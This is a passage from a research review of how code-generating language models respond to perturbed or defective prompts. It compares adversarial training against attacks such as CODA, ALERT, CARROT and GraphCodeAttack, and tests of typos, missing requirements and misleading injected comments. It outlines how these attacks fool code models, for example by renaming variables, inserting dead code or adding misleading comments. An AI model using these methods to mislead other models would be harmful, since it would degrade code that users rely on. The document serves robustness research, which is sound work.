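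The paper's strongest statistical result is the difference between original and fine-tuned models across 120 pairs (p = 2 × 10⁻²¹). Clean fine-tuning could have produced nearly all of this difference, so the result does not test the effect of perturbations.

Other tests do compare perturbed with clean fine-tuning. In these, relative drop was significantly lower after character-level, word-level and mixed training, but not after sentence-level training (p = 0.46). The p-value reported for character-level test prompts, 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ from 24 pairs, must be a mistake, because this test can't produce a value below about 10⁻⁷ with so few pairs. The reported test statistic implies a value slightly below 0.001, which is still significant. However, all of these tests use relative drop, so a lower clean score can contribute to a significant result.

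The authors regard mixed perturbations as the most realistic test. On those prompts, none of the four kinds of training significantly reduced the relative drop compared with clean fine-tuning (p-values from 0.09 to 0.56). Each comparison had only six pairs, so a moderate benefit could have gone undetected.

Fine-tuning also improved the style of the generated code, raising its average Pylint score from 6.00 to 6.67 out of 10. The gain depended little on the kind, share or amount of perturbed data, and the paper attributes it to fine-tuning itself. The pass rates on perturbed prompts support much the same interpretation.

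They acknowledge that models larger than the ones they tested, which had at most 7 billion parameters, may respond differently. They also can't tell whether the training method affected robustness, because they used LoRA for some models and full fine-tuning for others. They focused on Python, and preliminary tests in Java and C++ showed notably worse performance, which they suspect is partly due to having fewer training examples in those languages.

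The perturbations also changed only the descriptions, not the names of functions or variables. A fine-tuned model could therefore handle a garbled description by relying on a descriptive function name and the examples, and the training may have strengthened this reliance.

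## Training on one attack and testing on another

The study of 198 models altered its training prompts at random, and training on one level of perturbation usually didn't help with another. An attack might supply better training examples because it searches for alterations that make the model fail. Several studies have trained models against one attack and tested them against others, mostly using models that classify or summarise existing code. The training fixed between almost none and nearly all of the failures, depending on the task and the attack.

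### What carries over to code generation

A classifier reads a program and picks a label, such as "vulnerable" or "safe". Renaming a variable does not change the right label, so researchers can alter thousands of programs and reuse the original labels. Checking whether an alteration makes the model pick the wrong label takes a single prediction. Both steps are harder with a code generator, which usually works from an English description and has to write a whole program for each check.

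The percentages from classifiers are therefore a poor guide to how many failures the same training would fix in a code generator. The reasons the training succeeds or fails should carry over better, because in both settings it discourages a model from relying on a superficial cue only if that cue leads to wrong answers on the training examples.

### A cross-test of three attacks

*Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023) introduces an attack called CODA and compares it with two earlier ones. All three are meant to leave a program's behaviour unchanged.

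| Attack | What it changes | How it searches |
|---|---|---|
| CARROT | Renames variables and inserts dead code | Keeps the changes that most hurt the prediction |
| ALERT | Renames variables | Does the same, but prefers names that look natural |
| CODA | Rewrites loops, branches, calculations and constants, then renames variables | Borrows structures and names from programs with a different label |

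CODA starts from the model's second most likely label for the program under attack. It samples 256 training programs with that label, keeps the 64 most similar to the program under attack, and makes the program look more like them. In one example, CodeBERT correctly labelled a sorting function with 97% confidence. CODA turned the function's `for` loops into `while` loops and renamed `a` and `n` as `t` and `len`, names taken from a palindrome checker. CodeBERT then labelled the sorting function a palindrome checker with 91% confidence.

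The researchers fine-tuned CodeBERT, CodeT5 and GraphCodeBERT on five tasks each and tested the resulting 15 classifiers. GraphCodeBERT is a relative of CodeBERT that also tracks how values pass between variables. They split each test set in half and ran each attack only once, on the first half, against the original classifier. For every program, they kept a version that the classifier misclassified or, if the attack found none, the version that lowered its confidence most. They then added these versions to the training data, with the same number from each attack, and fine-tuned the classifier on the expanded data.

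They then tested the fine-tuned classifiers on the failures that each attack had found in the second half. The table gives the average percentage of these failures that the classifiers now labelled correctly.

| Trained on examples from | CARROT's failures | ALERT's failures | CODA's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARROT | 56.40 | 51.56 | 49.65 |
| ALERT | 46.57 | 58.94 | 58.15 |
| CODA | 62.19 | 65.67 | 73.95 |

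Every row has its highest figure where the training and test attacks match, although for ALERT the difference is tiny. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between examples from the same attack. These examples share patterns, such as the kind of name the attack uses, so a classifier trained on some of them has already been trained on patterns that appear in the others.

A stronger attack can outweigh this advantage. Training on CODA's examples repaired the most failures from all three attacks, including CARROT and ALERT. The CODA-trained versions of 15 classifiers were tested on failures from the two other attacks, giving 30 comparisons. They did best in 25, and the classifier trained on the matching attack did best in the other five.

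CODA's examples probably worked better because more of them were real failures. Depending on the model, CODA defeated the classifier on an average of 71 to 74% of programs, compared with 34 to 47% for the other attacks. Like them, it renames variables, but it also changes the program's structure. It does not insert dead code, and the paper doesn't separate CARROT's failures by type, so the 62% that CODA-trained classifiers repaired may mostly be failures caused by renamed variables.

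Two weaknesses in the experiment make all nine figures look better than they should. First, the researchers tested the fine-tuned classifiers only on old failures, and a new attack might have found new ones. Second, they did not fine-tune a control on clean data. The original classifier had got all the test examples wrong, often perhaps by a small margin, so any further training would have changed some of those predictions. Training on CODA's examples did not visibly harm performance on the original test sets, where average accuracy was 86.8% before and 86.9% after.

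### When transfer fails almost completely

*Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar cross-test with much less consistent results. The paper's attack, GraphCodeAttack, looks for code structures that are common in programs with one predicted label and rare in programs with another. It turns each structure into a template with blanks, uses a separate language model to fill the blanks, and inserts the result where it will never run.

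To train against GraphCodeAttack, the researchers inserted its patterns at random into about half of the training examples, without searching for the worst pattern for each program. For CARROT and ALERT, they used examples from actual attacks. Here is the percentage of altered programs that GraphCodeBERT labelled correctly when the task was to identify a program's author:

| Trained against | CARROT's examples | ALERT's examples | GraphCodeAttack's examples |
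|---|---|---|---|
| CARROT | 0.0 | 51.4 | 1.0 |
| ALERT | 2.5 | 96.2 | 2.7 |
| GraphCodeAttack | 2.5 | 91.4 | 41.4 |

Training against ALERT almost eliminated the failures ALERT caused but barely reduced those caused by the other attacks. The lack of improvement on CARROT's examples is striking because the version of CARROT used in this experiment, like ALERT, only renames variables. ALERT picks names that fit the surrounding code, whereas this version of CARROT picks them at random. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the less natural names are harder to defend against. If so, a model can learn to cope with plausible new names and still be misled by strange ones.

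Transfer was easy in the other direction, where training on GraphCodeAttack's inserted patterns repaired 91% of the failures ALERT caused, without deliberate renaming. Perhaps ALERT's natural-looking names cause shallower errors that almost any varied training can correct.

Training against the same attack used in testing did not guarantee success either. Training against CARROT repaired none of the failures CARROT caused. With CodeBERT on the same task, training against CARROT repaired 25%, while training against ALERT repaired 68%.

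By contrast, on the task of detecting whether two programs do the same thing, every form of training gave at least 90% accuracy on every attack's examples. Because the choice of attack mattered so little, the high accuracy may come from retraining itself. This study had no control model fine-tuned only on clean examples to test that.

The two cross-tests also disagree. For GraphCodeBERT on authorship, Tian and colleagues found that training on CARROT's examples repaired 82% of its failures, compared with 0% here. Both groups had to extend CARROT to new programming languages, and they evidently produced different attacks. Their success rates for ALERT on this classifier agree at about 61%, but CARROT succeeded 32% of the time in one study and 60% in the other. The authorship test set also has only 132 programs. So I would trust neither study's exact percentages, but the range of outcomes is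 informative.

### Training against sequences of transformations

An attacker can also make several changes in a row. Ramakrishnan and colleagues, whose models predicted a function's name from its body, extended the min-max formula to cover this:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{q \in Q_k} L(\theta, q(x), y)\right]$$

Here *q* is a sequence of *k* program transformations, and $Q_k$ contains every such sequence with every possible choice of inserted names or strings. The researchers used eight transformations: renaming a local variable, renaming a parameter, renaming a field, inserting dead code, inserting a print statement, replacing `true` or `false` with an equivalent expression, unrolling one step of a `while` loop, and wrapping the function in an error handler.

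Eight transformations give 32,768 sequences of length five, even before the attack chooses any names. That is too many to search during training, so the researchers trained with sequences of length one (*k* = 1). For each program, they used gradients to fill in the text of each transformation, then trained on the one that gave the highest loss.

They compared this with two methods that need less computation. Random augmentation adds one randomly altered copy of each program. The intermediate method picks the most damaging of the eight transformations but fills in names and strings at random. The table shows F1 scores averaged over four datasets for two types of model. One reads code as a sequence of tokens, and the other, code2seq, reads paths through the code's syntax tree. The attack makes one change and uses gradients to choose its text.

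| Training | Token model: clean | Attacked | code2seq: clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.3 | 19.7 | 39.4 | 22.2 |
| Random augmentation | 33.7 | 23.5 | 39.6 | 22.1 |
| Worst transformation, random text | 39.1 | 30.2 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| Worst transformation, worst text | 39.1 | 33.5 | 40.4 | 28.1 |

Searching for the worst case beat random augmentation by 10 points for the token model and 6 for code2seq. For the token model, two-thirds of that advantage came from choosing the transformation and a third from choosing the text. Random augmentation didn't help code2seq. The researchers suggest that code2seq is harder to protect because a single change can alter many of the paths it reads.

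The token model's clean score also rose by almost 6 points, so some of its gain under attack comes from general improvement. But the drop in its score under attack also shrank, from 13.7 points to 5.6.

The model in the last row has an advantage because the test chose its text by the same gradient method as the training. Against attacks with random text, models trained with the two search-based methods were about equally robust. The gradient search is therefore mainly useful if someone is deliberately trying to defeat the model. Typos and odd names from ordinary users are more like the random attack.

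Training on single changes also helped against sequences of five changes. On one Java dataset, the gradient attack with five changes cut the ordinary token model's score from 32.3 to 9.8. The adversarially trained model fell from 37.8 to 29.7, not much below the 32.8 it scored against one change. The five-change attack tried only a random sample of the possible sequences, so a full search might have lowered the scores further. All eight transformations had appeared in training, so only the length of the sequence was new.

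### How often to search again

In *CLAWSAT*, Jia, Srikant and colleagues (2022) generated adversarial examples less often than adversarial training normally does, which is for every batch. They made one full pass through the clean data, then attacked the model and made a second pass through the altered programs. They had pretrained the model to represent original and adversarially altered programs similarly, and they thought constant adversarial updates would overwrite what it had learned.

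The slower schedule raised the F1 score for summarising Python functions from 32.7 to 40.7 under attack and from 33.0 to 42.1 on clean code. The new clean score is 5.6 points higher than the same pretrained model reached with clean fine-tuning alone. A gain that large on clean code suggests that the second pass gave the model more useful training, but the paper has no control in which the clean model received the same number of updates.

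The benefit almost disappeared on code completion, the task closest to code generation, in which the model wrote the next six tokens of a program. Under attack, the model scored 57.1 with a new search for every batch and 57.2 with one search per pass, a difference well within the variation between runs. The schedule is therefore unlikely to matter much for a code generator.

A more relevant comparison from the same experiment is between standard adversarial training and clean fine-tuning. Adversarial training raised the completion score under attack from 54.8 to 57.1, while the clean score fell only from 57.7 to 57.4. The gain is on a task that involves writing code, but training and testing used the same attack.

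### Secure code under altered prompts

Researchers have also fine-tuned code generators to avoid security flaws, but a model trained on certain kinds of prompt may produce those flaws again when the wording changes. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, tested this on SafeCoder and on SVEN, which steers a model by placing learned numbers before the prompt. They also tested PromSec, which rewrites prompts without training the code generator.

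One alteration turned the comments in the prompt into a beginner's informal question. Another reversed a comment about security, turning a request for a precaution into a request to omit it. An automatic scanner rated 89.0% of SafeCoder's programs as secure before the alterations, 86.3% with the informal question and 80.6% with the reversed comment. One version of SVEN started at 93.7% and lost about 9 points with the informal question and about 13 with the reversed comment.

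Only the informal question tests brittleness. A reversed comment changes what the user has asked for, so a model that complies has interpreted the prompt correctly. Compliance may still be a security problem, but training for robustness to rewording should not fix it.

The researchers also tested the same changes on a version of SVEN that steers the model towards insecure code. Its programs became more secure, and the share that were secure rose from 35.2% to 46.3% with the reversed comment. So the altered prompts seem to have weakened SVEN's steering towards both secure and insecure code.

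The scanner's ratings make all of these methods look better than they are, because a broken program may have no flaw that the scanner recognises. When programs had to pass tests of both function and security, SVEN succeeded 5.8% of the time and SafeCoder 3.0%, even with the original prompts. The informal question lowered these rates to 2.1% and 1.3%. The share of prompts for which SafeCoder produced any program also fell, from 73% to 46%.

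Tessa and colleagues say the share of secure, working programs collapses to between 3 and 17% under attack. That overstates the effect, because their combined measure was only 7 to 15.5% before any alteration, and the reversed comment raised it for two of the three methods. The measure is also supposed to count only programs that pass every check, including the tests, so it should not exceed the pass rate on the tests alone, but it does in all nine cases. The audit is good evidence that these methods rarely produced secure, working code, but weaker evidence about how much rewording mattered.

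### Reinforcement learning on altered prompts

Consistency training rewards a model for giving the same answer to different wordings of a task. Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, combine this idea with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Their method, NTRL-Code, needs no correct programs and no tests:

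1. The model rewrites the altered prompt to remove errors. If the rewrite changes the prompt's length by more than half, the method discards it and keeps the altered prompt.
2. The model generates 64 programs from the cleaned prompt. The method groups those with the same structure, ignoring names, and takes one program from the largest group as the target.
3. The model generates 32 programs from the altered prompt. Each earns a reward according to how closely it resembles the target, with smaller rewards for having a valid format and avoiding repetition.
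4. Training makes programs with higher rewards more likely.

The model thus learns to respond to a messy prompt as it would to a tidy one. After training without the cleaning step, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B solved 51.2% of HumanEval problems with character-level errors, down from 53.0% before training. With the cleaning step, it solved 55.5%. The target can still be wrong, because nothing checks that the most common program is correct.

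Most of the paper's results come from models that had trained on the very prompts used to test them, though without the answers. Averaged over three benchmarks and three kinds of perturbation, the gains were 3 to 4 points for models with 1.3 to 32 billion parameters. In one further experiment, the researchers trained the smallest model on paraphrased HumanEval prompts and tested it on other kinds of perturbation:

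| Test prompts | Before | Trained on the same kind | Trained on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character errors | 53.0 | 55.5 | 53.7 |
| Word changes | 54.3 | 59.1 | 56.1 |

Training on paraphrases produced about a third of the gain from training on the same type of attack used in the test. It helped the model solve one extra problem with character errors and three with word changes, compared with four and eight when the training and test attacks matched.

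Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned more than a particular pattern of noise. But the paraphrased prompts and the test prompts described the same 164 tasks, so the model had practised the tasks themselves, which could account for a gain of one to three problems. Training on clean versions of the prompts would have provided a control.

In a separate test, the researchers trained the model on HumanEval and tested it on LeetCode problems, where its score rose 1.1 to 1.7 points from a baseline of 3 to 5%. The tasks were new this time, but the training and test prompts apparently had the same kind of perturbation. A stricter test would use both new tasks and a new kind of perturbation.

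### What determines transfer

Training on one attack is most likely to help against another when both exploit the same weakness. Training on random word edits did little to improve the models' performance on AlgoLisp problems with swapped variables because the models could still use their shortcut.

*CLAWSAT* provides another example. When Jia and colleagues fine-tuned their model only on inserted code, its F1 score under attack was about 35. Fine-tuning only on replaced names and values gave about 40, almost as high as fine-tuning on both. If the test attack used both kinds of change, as the paper's description suggests, then training on replacements prepared the model for most of the attack, while training on insertions did not. Two perturbations can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are for training, and a developer with limited time should find out which one does more damage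 before choosing what to train on.

The range of examples within each kind of attack also matters. GraphCodeBERT learned to handle ALERT's natural-looking names but not CARROT's random ones. Similarly, a code generator could be trained on sensible synonyms for a function's name and then tested on `func`, or on a name that describes a different task. More changes of a familiar kind are easier for a model to handle. Jia and colleagues trained their model with one altered place per program, and its score fell only from 40.7 to 38.1 when the attack altered five places.

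These experiments also suggest that a convincing test for code generation would need a held-out perturbation, a control fine-tuned on clean data, new tasks, and a fresh attack on the trained model. None of the studies described here meets all four conditions.

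## How recent models respond to altered descriptions

In most tests of code generation, typos and changes of wording do little harm to models from 2025 and 2026, but missing requirements still cause many failures. Both findings matter for adversarial training and longer task descriptions, because most of the evidence for these remedies comes from older models that harmless changes could mislead, and because a model should not learn to ignore a missing requirement.

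### From Codex to ChatGPT

An early sign of improvement came in 2023, when Shirafuji, Watanobe and colleagues compared four models on 40 introductory problems from a programming website (*Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems*). They presented each problem in five formats, from raw HTML to tidy Markdown, without changing the task, and generated 100 programs for each version. The table gives the percentage of correct programs in each model's worst and best formats.

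| Model | Worst format | Best format |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 9.2 | 11.7 |
| Codex | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT | 72.0 | 75.9 |
| ChatGPT | 88.6 | 90.1 |

Format made a difference of 9 points for Codex but only 1.5 for ChatGPT. CodeGen's narrow range means little because it solved so few problems.

Codex also relied on the variable names in the descriptions. On ten of the problems, replacing the names with long random strings lowered its score from 54.9% to 34.0%, and using plain letters such as *a* and *b* lowered it from 54.6% to 42.0%. Synonyms, such as "compute" for "calculate", made no significant difference. Shirafuji and colleagues ran these tests only on Codex, so their evidence that the newer models were more robust is limited to formatting. They also acknowledge that the models may have seen the problems in training.

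### The smallest change that causes a failure

In their work on micro operational robustness, Paul and colleagues asked how far a description has to move from the original before a model fails. For a description *t* and a model *M*, they define the minimal distance to failure as

$$\Delta(t, M) = \min_{x}\,\{\lVert x, t \rVert : M \text{ fails on } x\}$$

Here *x* is any reworded version of the description, and the double bars stand for a measure of the distance between two texts. The researchers generated an average of 236 versions of each description by replacing words with others of similar meaning. They sorted the versions by distance and had the model write a program for each in turn until one was wrong. This took about 15 programs per task, and they averaged the results over 900 tasks.

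On average, the models first failed after two or three words had been replaced with words of similar meaning. They failed sooner on complex tasks and on advanced topics such as multi-threading.

The paper dates from November 2026, but the models were Gemini Pro, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon 7B, all from 2023 or earlier, so the result does not describe current models. The measure is also stricter than an average score because the procedure keeps going until it finds a failure. Some of those failures may be the fault of the new wording rather than the model, because the researchers chose replacements by their closeness in an embedding, where words with different or even opposite meanings, such as "ascending" and "descending", can be close together.

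### Typos, vague wording and missing requirements

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested ten models. Eight were open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. The problems came from HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems. The researchers had GPT-5-mini write three defective versions of each description:

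- **Missing requirement:** the description loses one condition. "Sort a given matrix in ascending order" becomes "sort a given matrix".
- **Vague wording:** less specific words replace precise ones, and functions and inputs may get vaguer names. A function called `intersperse` becomes `place_between`.
- **Typos and formatting:** the text gains spelling mistakes, broken brackets or disturbed spacing.

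Three researchers checked a sample of 100 defective descriptions and judged that 97% had the intended kind of defect. The table gives pass@1, with averages calculated from the ten models' individual scores.

| Benchmark | Model | Original | Missing requirement | Vague wording | Typos and formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | GPT-5-mini | 96.3 | 86.6 | 89.0 | 93.3 |
| HumanEval | Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.7 | 86.0 | 89.0 | 95.7 |
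| HumanEval | Average of ten | 73.1 | 61.4 | 66.0 | 72.1 |
| MBPP | GPT-5-mini | 49.7 | 44.6 | 46.9 | 49.5 |
| MBPP | Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.0 | 44.1 | 50.3 | 53.5 |
| MBPP | Average of ten | 45.6 | 37.7 | 43.2 | 45.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5-mini | 52.5 | 48.5 | 52.5 | 53.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 49.9 | 50.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Average of ten | 24.4 | 23.5 | 24.2 | 24.0 |

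Typos and bad formatting lowered the models' scores by an average of about one point on HumanEval and by less on the other two benchmarks. A missing requirement lowered HumanEval scores by an average of 12 points, and by as much as 15.3 for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. Claude Sonnet 4's HumanEval score did not drop with typos but fell by nearly 10 points with missing requirements.

Typos are harmful in some settings. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 100 maths word problems. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 70% when the text contained swapped letters, even though the model wrote out its reasoning. This may be partly because a maths problem has no function name or worked example to compensate for a typo.

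Vague wording lowered HumanEval scores moderately, by an average of 7 points. This category combines vaguer descriptions with vaguer function names, so the scores don't show which caused the drop. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 lost about as much as the average model, so these models were still somewhat sensitive to wording or names in 2025.

### Redundancy in longer descriptions

All three defects did much less harm on LiveCodeBench. Akli and colleagues attribute this to its richer descriptions, which include input limits, format rules and worked examples that often repeat the same information. One problem is to find the smallest possible sum of a list of "distinct positive integers" in which no two numbers add up to *k*. In the defective version, the quoted phrase becomes just "integers". Taken literally, that version has no answer, because negative numbers could make the sum arbitrarily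 small. But an example still gives 18 as the answer for five numbers and *k* = 4, so an attentive reader can infer that negative numbers are not allowed.

This explanation fits the view that completeness matters more than length, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit. Most of the open models solved fewer than a quarter of the LiveCodeBench problems, so their scores had little room to fall. The researchers describe all changes on this benchmark as within 2 points, but GPT-5-mini's score fell 4.0 points when a requirement was missing, or about 42 of the 1,055 problems. Its relative drop was 7.6%, not much smaller than its 10.1% drop on HumanEval. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a clearer difference, with a relative drop of 10.1% on HumanEval and 2.9% on LiveCodeBench.

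A companion study, *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026), counted how often a defect in the task description turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. There were 0.40 improvements for every loss on HumanEval and 0.99 on LiveCodeBench, where the two almost cancelled out.

The researchers think some improvements occurred because the alteration removed a misleading cue from the prompt. One problem was to find the shortest route that visits every city in a road network. The correct answer is twice the total length of the roads, minus the length of the longest path through the network. Given the original description, a model subtracted only the longest single road. After the researchers deleted an upper limit on road lengths, it subtracted the longest path. They suggest that the limit, together with a warning about overflow,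 had steered the model towards the wrong formula.

One such case could easily be chance, since any edit to a prompt can change the output. The 69 LiveCodeBench problems on which several models improved are better evidence, although a few of those would be expected by chance with so many problems, models and defects tested.

### Ambiguity and contradiction

Larger changes to the task do far more damage. Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, had GPT-4 make HumanEval and MBPP descriptions incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. Five researchers reviewed all the results and corrected the unsuitable ones. These are pass@1 scores on HumanEval for three of the seven models:

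| Model | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.8 | 45.1 | 34.8 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 86.0 | 61.1 | 56.1 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 75.6 | 53.0 | 41.5 | 8.5 |

Larbi and colleagues summarise the losses as 20 to 40 points. That range fits the results for incomplete and ambiguous descriptions, which lowered the seven models' scores on HumanEval by an average of 22 and 27 points respectively. Contradictory descriptions lowered scores by an average of 61 points on HumanEval and about 25 on MBPP.

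The losses from incomplete descriptions are nearly twice as large as those Akli and colleagues found on the same benchmark. Differences between the models tested do not explain the gap, because DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B lost 22.6 points in the 2025 experiment but 15.3 in the 2026 one. The 2026 researchers deleted exactly one requirement, whereas the 2025 instructions to GPT-4 allowed it to remove one or more, including key inputs or instructions. The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on how much the researchers removed.

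### Why a typo and a missing requirement need different responses

A typo in a task description usually leaves only one plausible reading, so the model should write the program it would have written without the typo. If a requirement is missing, several programs are plausible, and the model has no general reason to produce the one the original author had in mind. It can look for the missing fact elsewhere in the prompt, state an assumption or ask the user.

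The tests nevertheless count only that program as correct. One MBPP task asks for the volume of a triangular prism. When Larbi and colleagues left out the word "triangular", a model wrote a function that takes the area of the base as an input. This is a sensible way to calculate the volume of any prism, but the function fails the tests, which supply the dimensions of a triangle. Scoring is even harder when a description contains two incompatible requirements, because a model may fail the original tests by following the wrong one or by trying to follow both.

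Training a model to be invariant to missing requirements could therefore do harm. Suppose the training data pairs descriptions with and without "triangular" and gives the same program for both. The model then learns to assume that an unspecified prism is triangular, and perhaps that the word hardly matters. Applying CodeFort's pairing loss to such pairs would reinforce this, because the loss penalises any difference between the model's predictions. Mouselinos and colleagues followed a sounder rule and deleted a keyword only if related information remained elsewhere in the prompt.

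A model has to notice a problem in a description before it can ask about it, and models were not good at this. Larbi and colleagues asked seven models to sort clear descriptions from unclear ones. The best scored 0.47 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Akli and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to label descriptions as clean, vague, badly formatted or missing a requirement. GPT-5-mini chose the right label 46% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 51% of the time.

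Training on altered descriptions was more useful for this purpose. Akli and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to apply the same four labels, and it was right 81% of the time. The model may have learned to recognise GPT-5-mini's style, because GPT-5-mini had written the defects in both the training and the test data. In a harder test on unaltered benchmark descriptions, the model flagged 33 of 197 from MBPP as incomplete, and three researchers agreed in 24 cases.

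Flawed benchmark tasks like these matter more as models improve. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a corrected version of a benchmark for work on real software projects, was a response to evidence that task defects account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

### Misleading comments

Extra text can mislead a model even when the original description is complete. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models for Code* (Hossen and Hei, 2025) tests this with a method called DegradePrompter, in which GPT-4 Turbo reads a problem and adds up to three lines of misleading code or comments after it. For example, a comment might recommend an unsuitable algorithm. The method does not check whether the lines mislead the model under test, so it is not strictly an attack.

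The researchers also tried a remedy that requires no training. They warned the model that the problem might contain misleading code and told it to concentrate on the main task. The table gives pass@1 for five of the models they tested, which date from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | HumanEval: clean | Misleading lines | With warning | MBPP: clean | Misleading lines | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
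| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 90.2 | 91.8 | 87.0 | 74.9 | 81.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 82.3 | 62.6 | 72.0 | 78.7 | 61.7 | 74.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 74.8 | 56.2 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 64.7 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 75.7 | 66.1 | 73.7 | 78.3 | 67.8 | 71.8 |
| WizardCoder 15B | 55.3 | 36.3 | 39.5 | 61.6 | 46.4 | 49.2 |

Hossen and Hei conclude that commercial models are more resilient than open ones. This is true of GPT-4o on HumanEval, but DeepSeek-Coder 33B, an open model, had smaller relative drops than Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash on both benchmarks.

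With the warning, Gemini regained almost all of the points it had lost on HumanEval, so it could evidently solve most of those problems once warned about the misleading text. WizardCoder regained only 3 of the 19 points it had lost. The researchers did not test the warning on clean prompts, so some of the gains may come from the extra instructions. Phind, another open model, scored slightly higher with misleading lines and a warning than on the clean problems.

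### Coding agents and ordinary requests

People now often use models as coding agents, which can search a project's files, edit them and run commands. An agent has more ways to recover from a poor description because it can look for missing information in the code.

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared 718 real requests to coding agents with the tasks in two benchmarks drawn from software projects, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Of the real requests, 88% contained little more than a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of the benchmark tasks. The real requests were also mostly casual in style, while the benchmark tasks were mostly formal.

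The researchers then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks so that they could change the style and the information separately. These are the percentages of 192 bugs that four of the models fixed, averaged over three runs:

| Request | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiMo V2.5 Pro | MiMo V2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.4 | 56.2 | 54.9 | 54.5 |
| Casual wording, same information | 57.8 | 56.4 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
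| Problem and desired behaviour | 56.6 | 52.8 | 55.4 | 52.8 |
| Problem only | 48.1 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 45.7 |

The casual wording made no difference on average. On requests for new features, it lowered the score by an average of 1.8 points, but none of the individual differences was statistically significant. Removing the desired behaviour from a bug report lowered the score by 8 points. Including steps for reproducing the bug and details of the user's system made requests much longer but did not measurably improve the score.

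Across seven models and both kinds of task, requests with realistic amounts of information lowered the success rate by 6.4 points. Most of the agents took slightly more steps on these requests, but the extra exploration did not make up for the missing facts. Each agent received a single message and could not ask the user questions.

This is the most direct evidence that rewording is no longer a serious problem for recent models, but it has two limitations. The rewriting was mild because it kept error messages, code and file names intact, and nobody searched for wordings that would make the agents fail. Kim and colleagues also did not test the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

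Agents can still depend on cues in the project itself. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports that performance on SWE-bench fell by 6.0 to 14.4% when models worked on versions of the projects without their familiar features. Agents that explored more recovered better. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) compares four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, on original projects and rewritten ones that behave identically. A model that coped well with one project or set of tools could be the most brittle with another. The test had only 54 tasks, but it suggests that a single robustness score for a model can be misleading.

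*SWE-Shift* (2026) gives the newest models a different test, changing the task or its environment while an agent is working. It tested 17 systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and agents that succeeded under unchanged conditions often failed after an update. The agent has to notice and act on these changes, so training it to ignore changes would make it perform worse.

### Renamed variables

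Renaming variables in existing code also affects some recent models more than others. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, gave models short Python programs and asked them to predict the output. They then replaced the variable names with common but irrelevant ones from other projects. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99% to about 76%, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 98%.

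GPT-5.2 lost just as much when the researchers kept the names but altered the programs' structure, for example by inserting dead code. It also lost about 20 points when they changed only the programs' inputs. Because such different changes lowered its score by similar amounts, dependence on names is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Familiarity with the original test questions, which are public, is another possible explanation. Gemini 3 Pro scored 96% on the restructured programs, so dead code does not always cause the collapse that CodeFort reported in older models, at least when a model is reading code.

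Misleading names are harder to handle than irrelevant ones. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports that misleading names can confuse both people and models, and that models trained to reason before answering are more robust.

### Whether developers train on altered prompts

It is unclear why newer models handle typos and rewording better. Shirafuji and colleagues point out that InstructGPT and ChatGPT learned from human ratings of their answers. Hossen and Hei suggest that commercial developers used special techniques to make their models resilient. Neither group tested its explanation, and Hossen and Hei list the training data of all three commercial models as proprietary. In the study of 198 models, ordinary fine-tuning produced nearly all the improvement, so better results on altered prompts are not evidence that developers train on such prompts, though they may well do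 so.

WizardCoder is an exception because its training method is public. Some of its training tasks included erroneous code as a deliberate distraction, yet misleading lines lowered the 15-billion-parameter version's HumanEval score by 34%, the largest relative drop among the open models in the main comparison. The score of a later 33-billion-parameter version fell by 17%. Hossen and Hei think this version was more resilient probably in part because it was built on a DeepSeek model.
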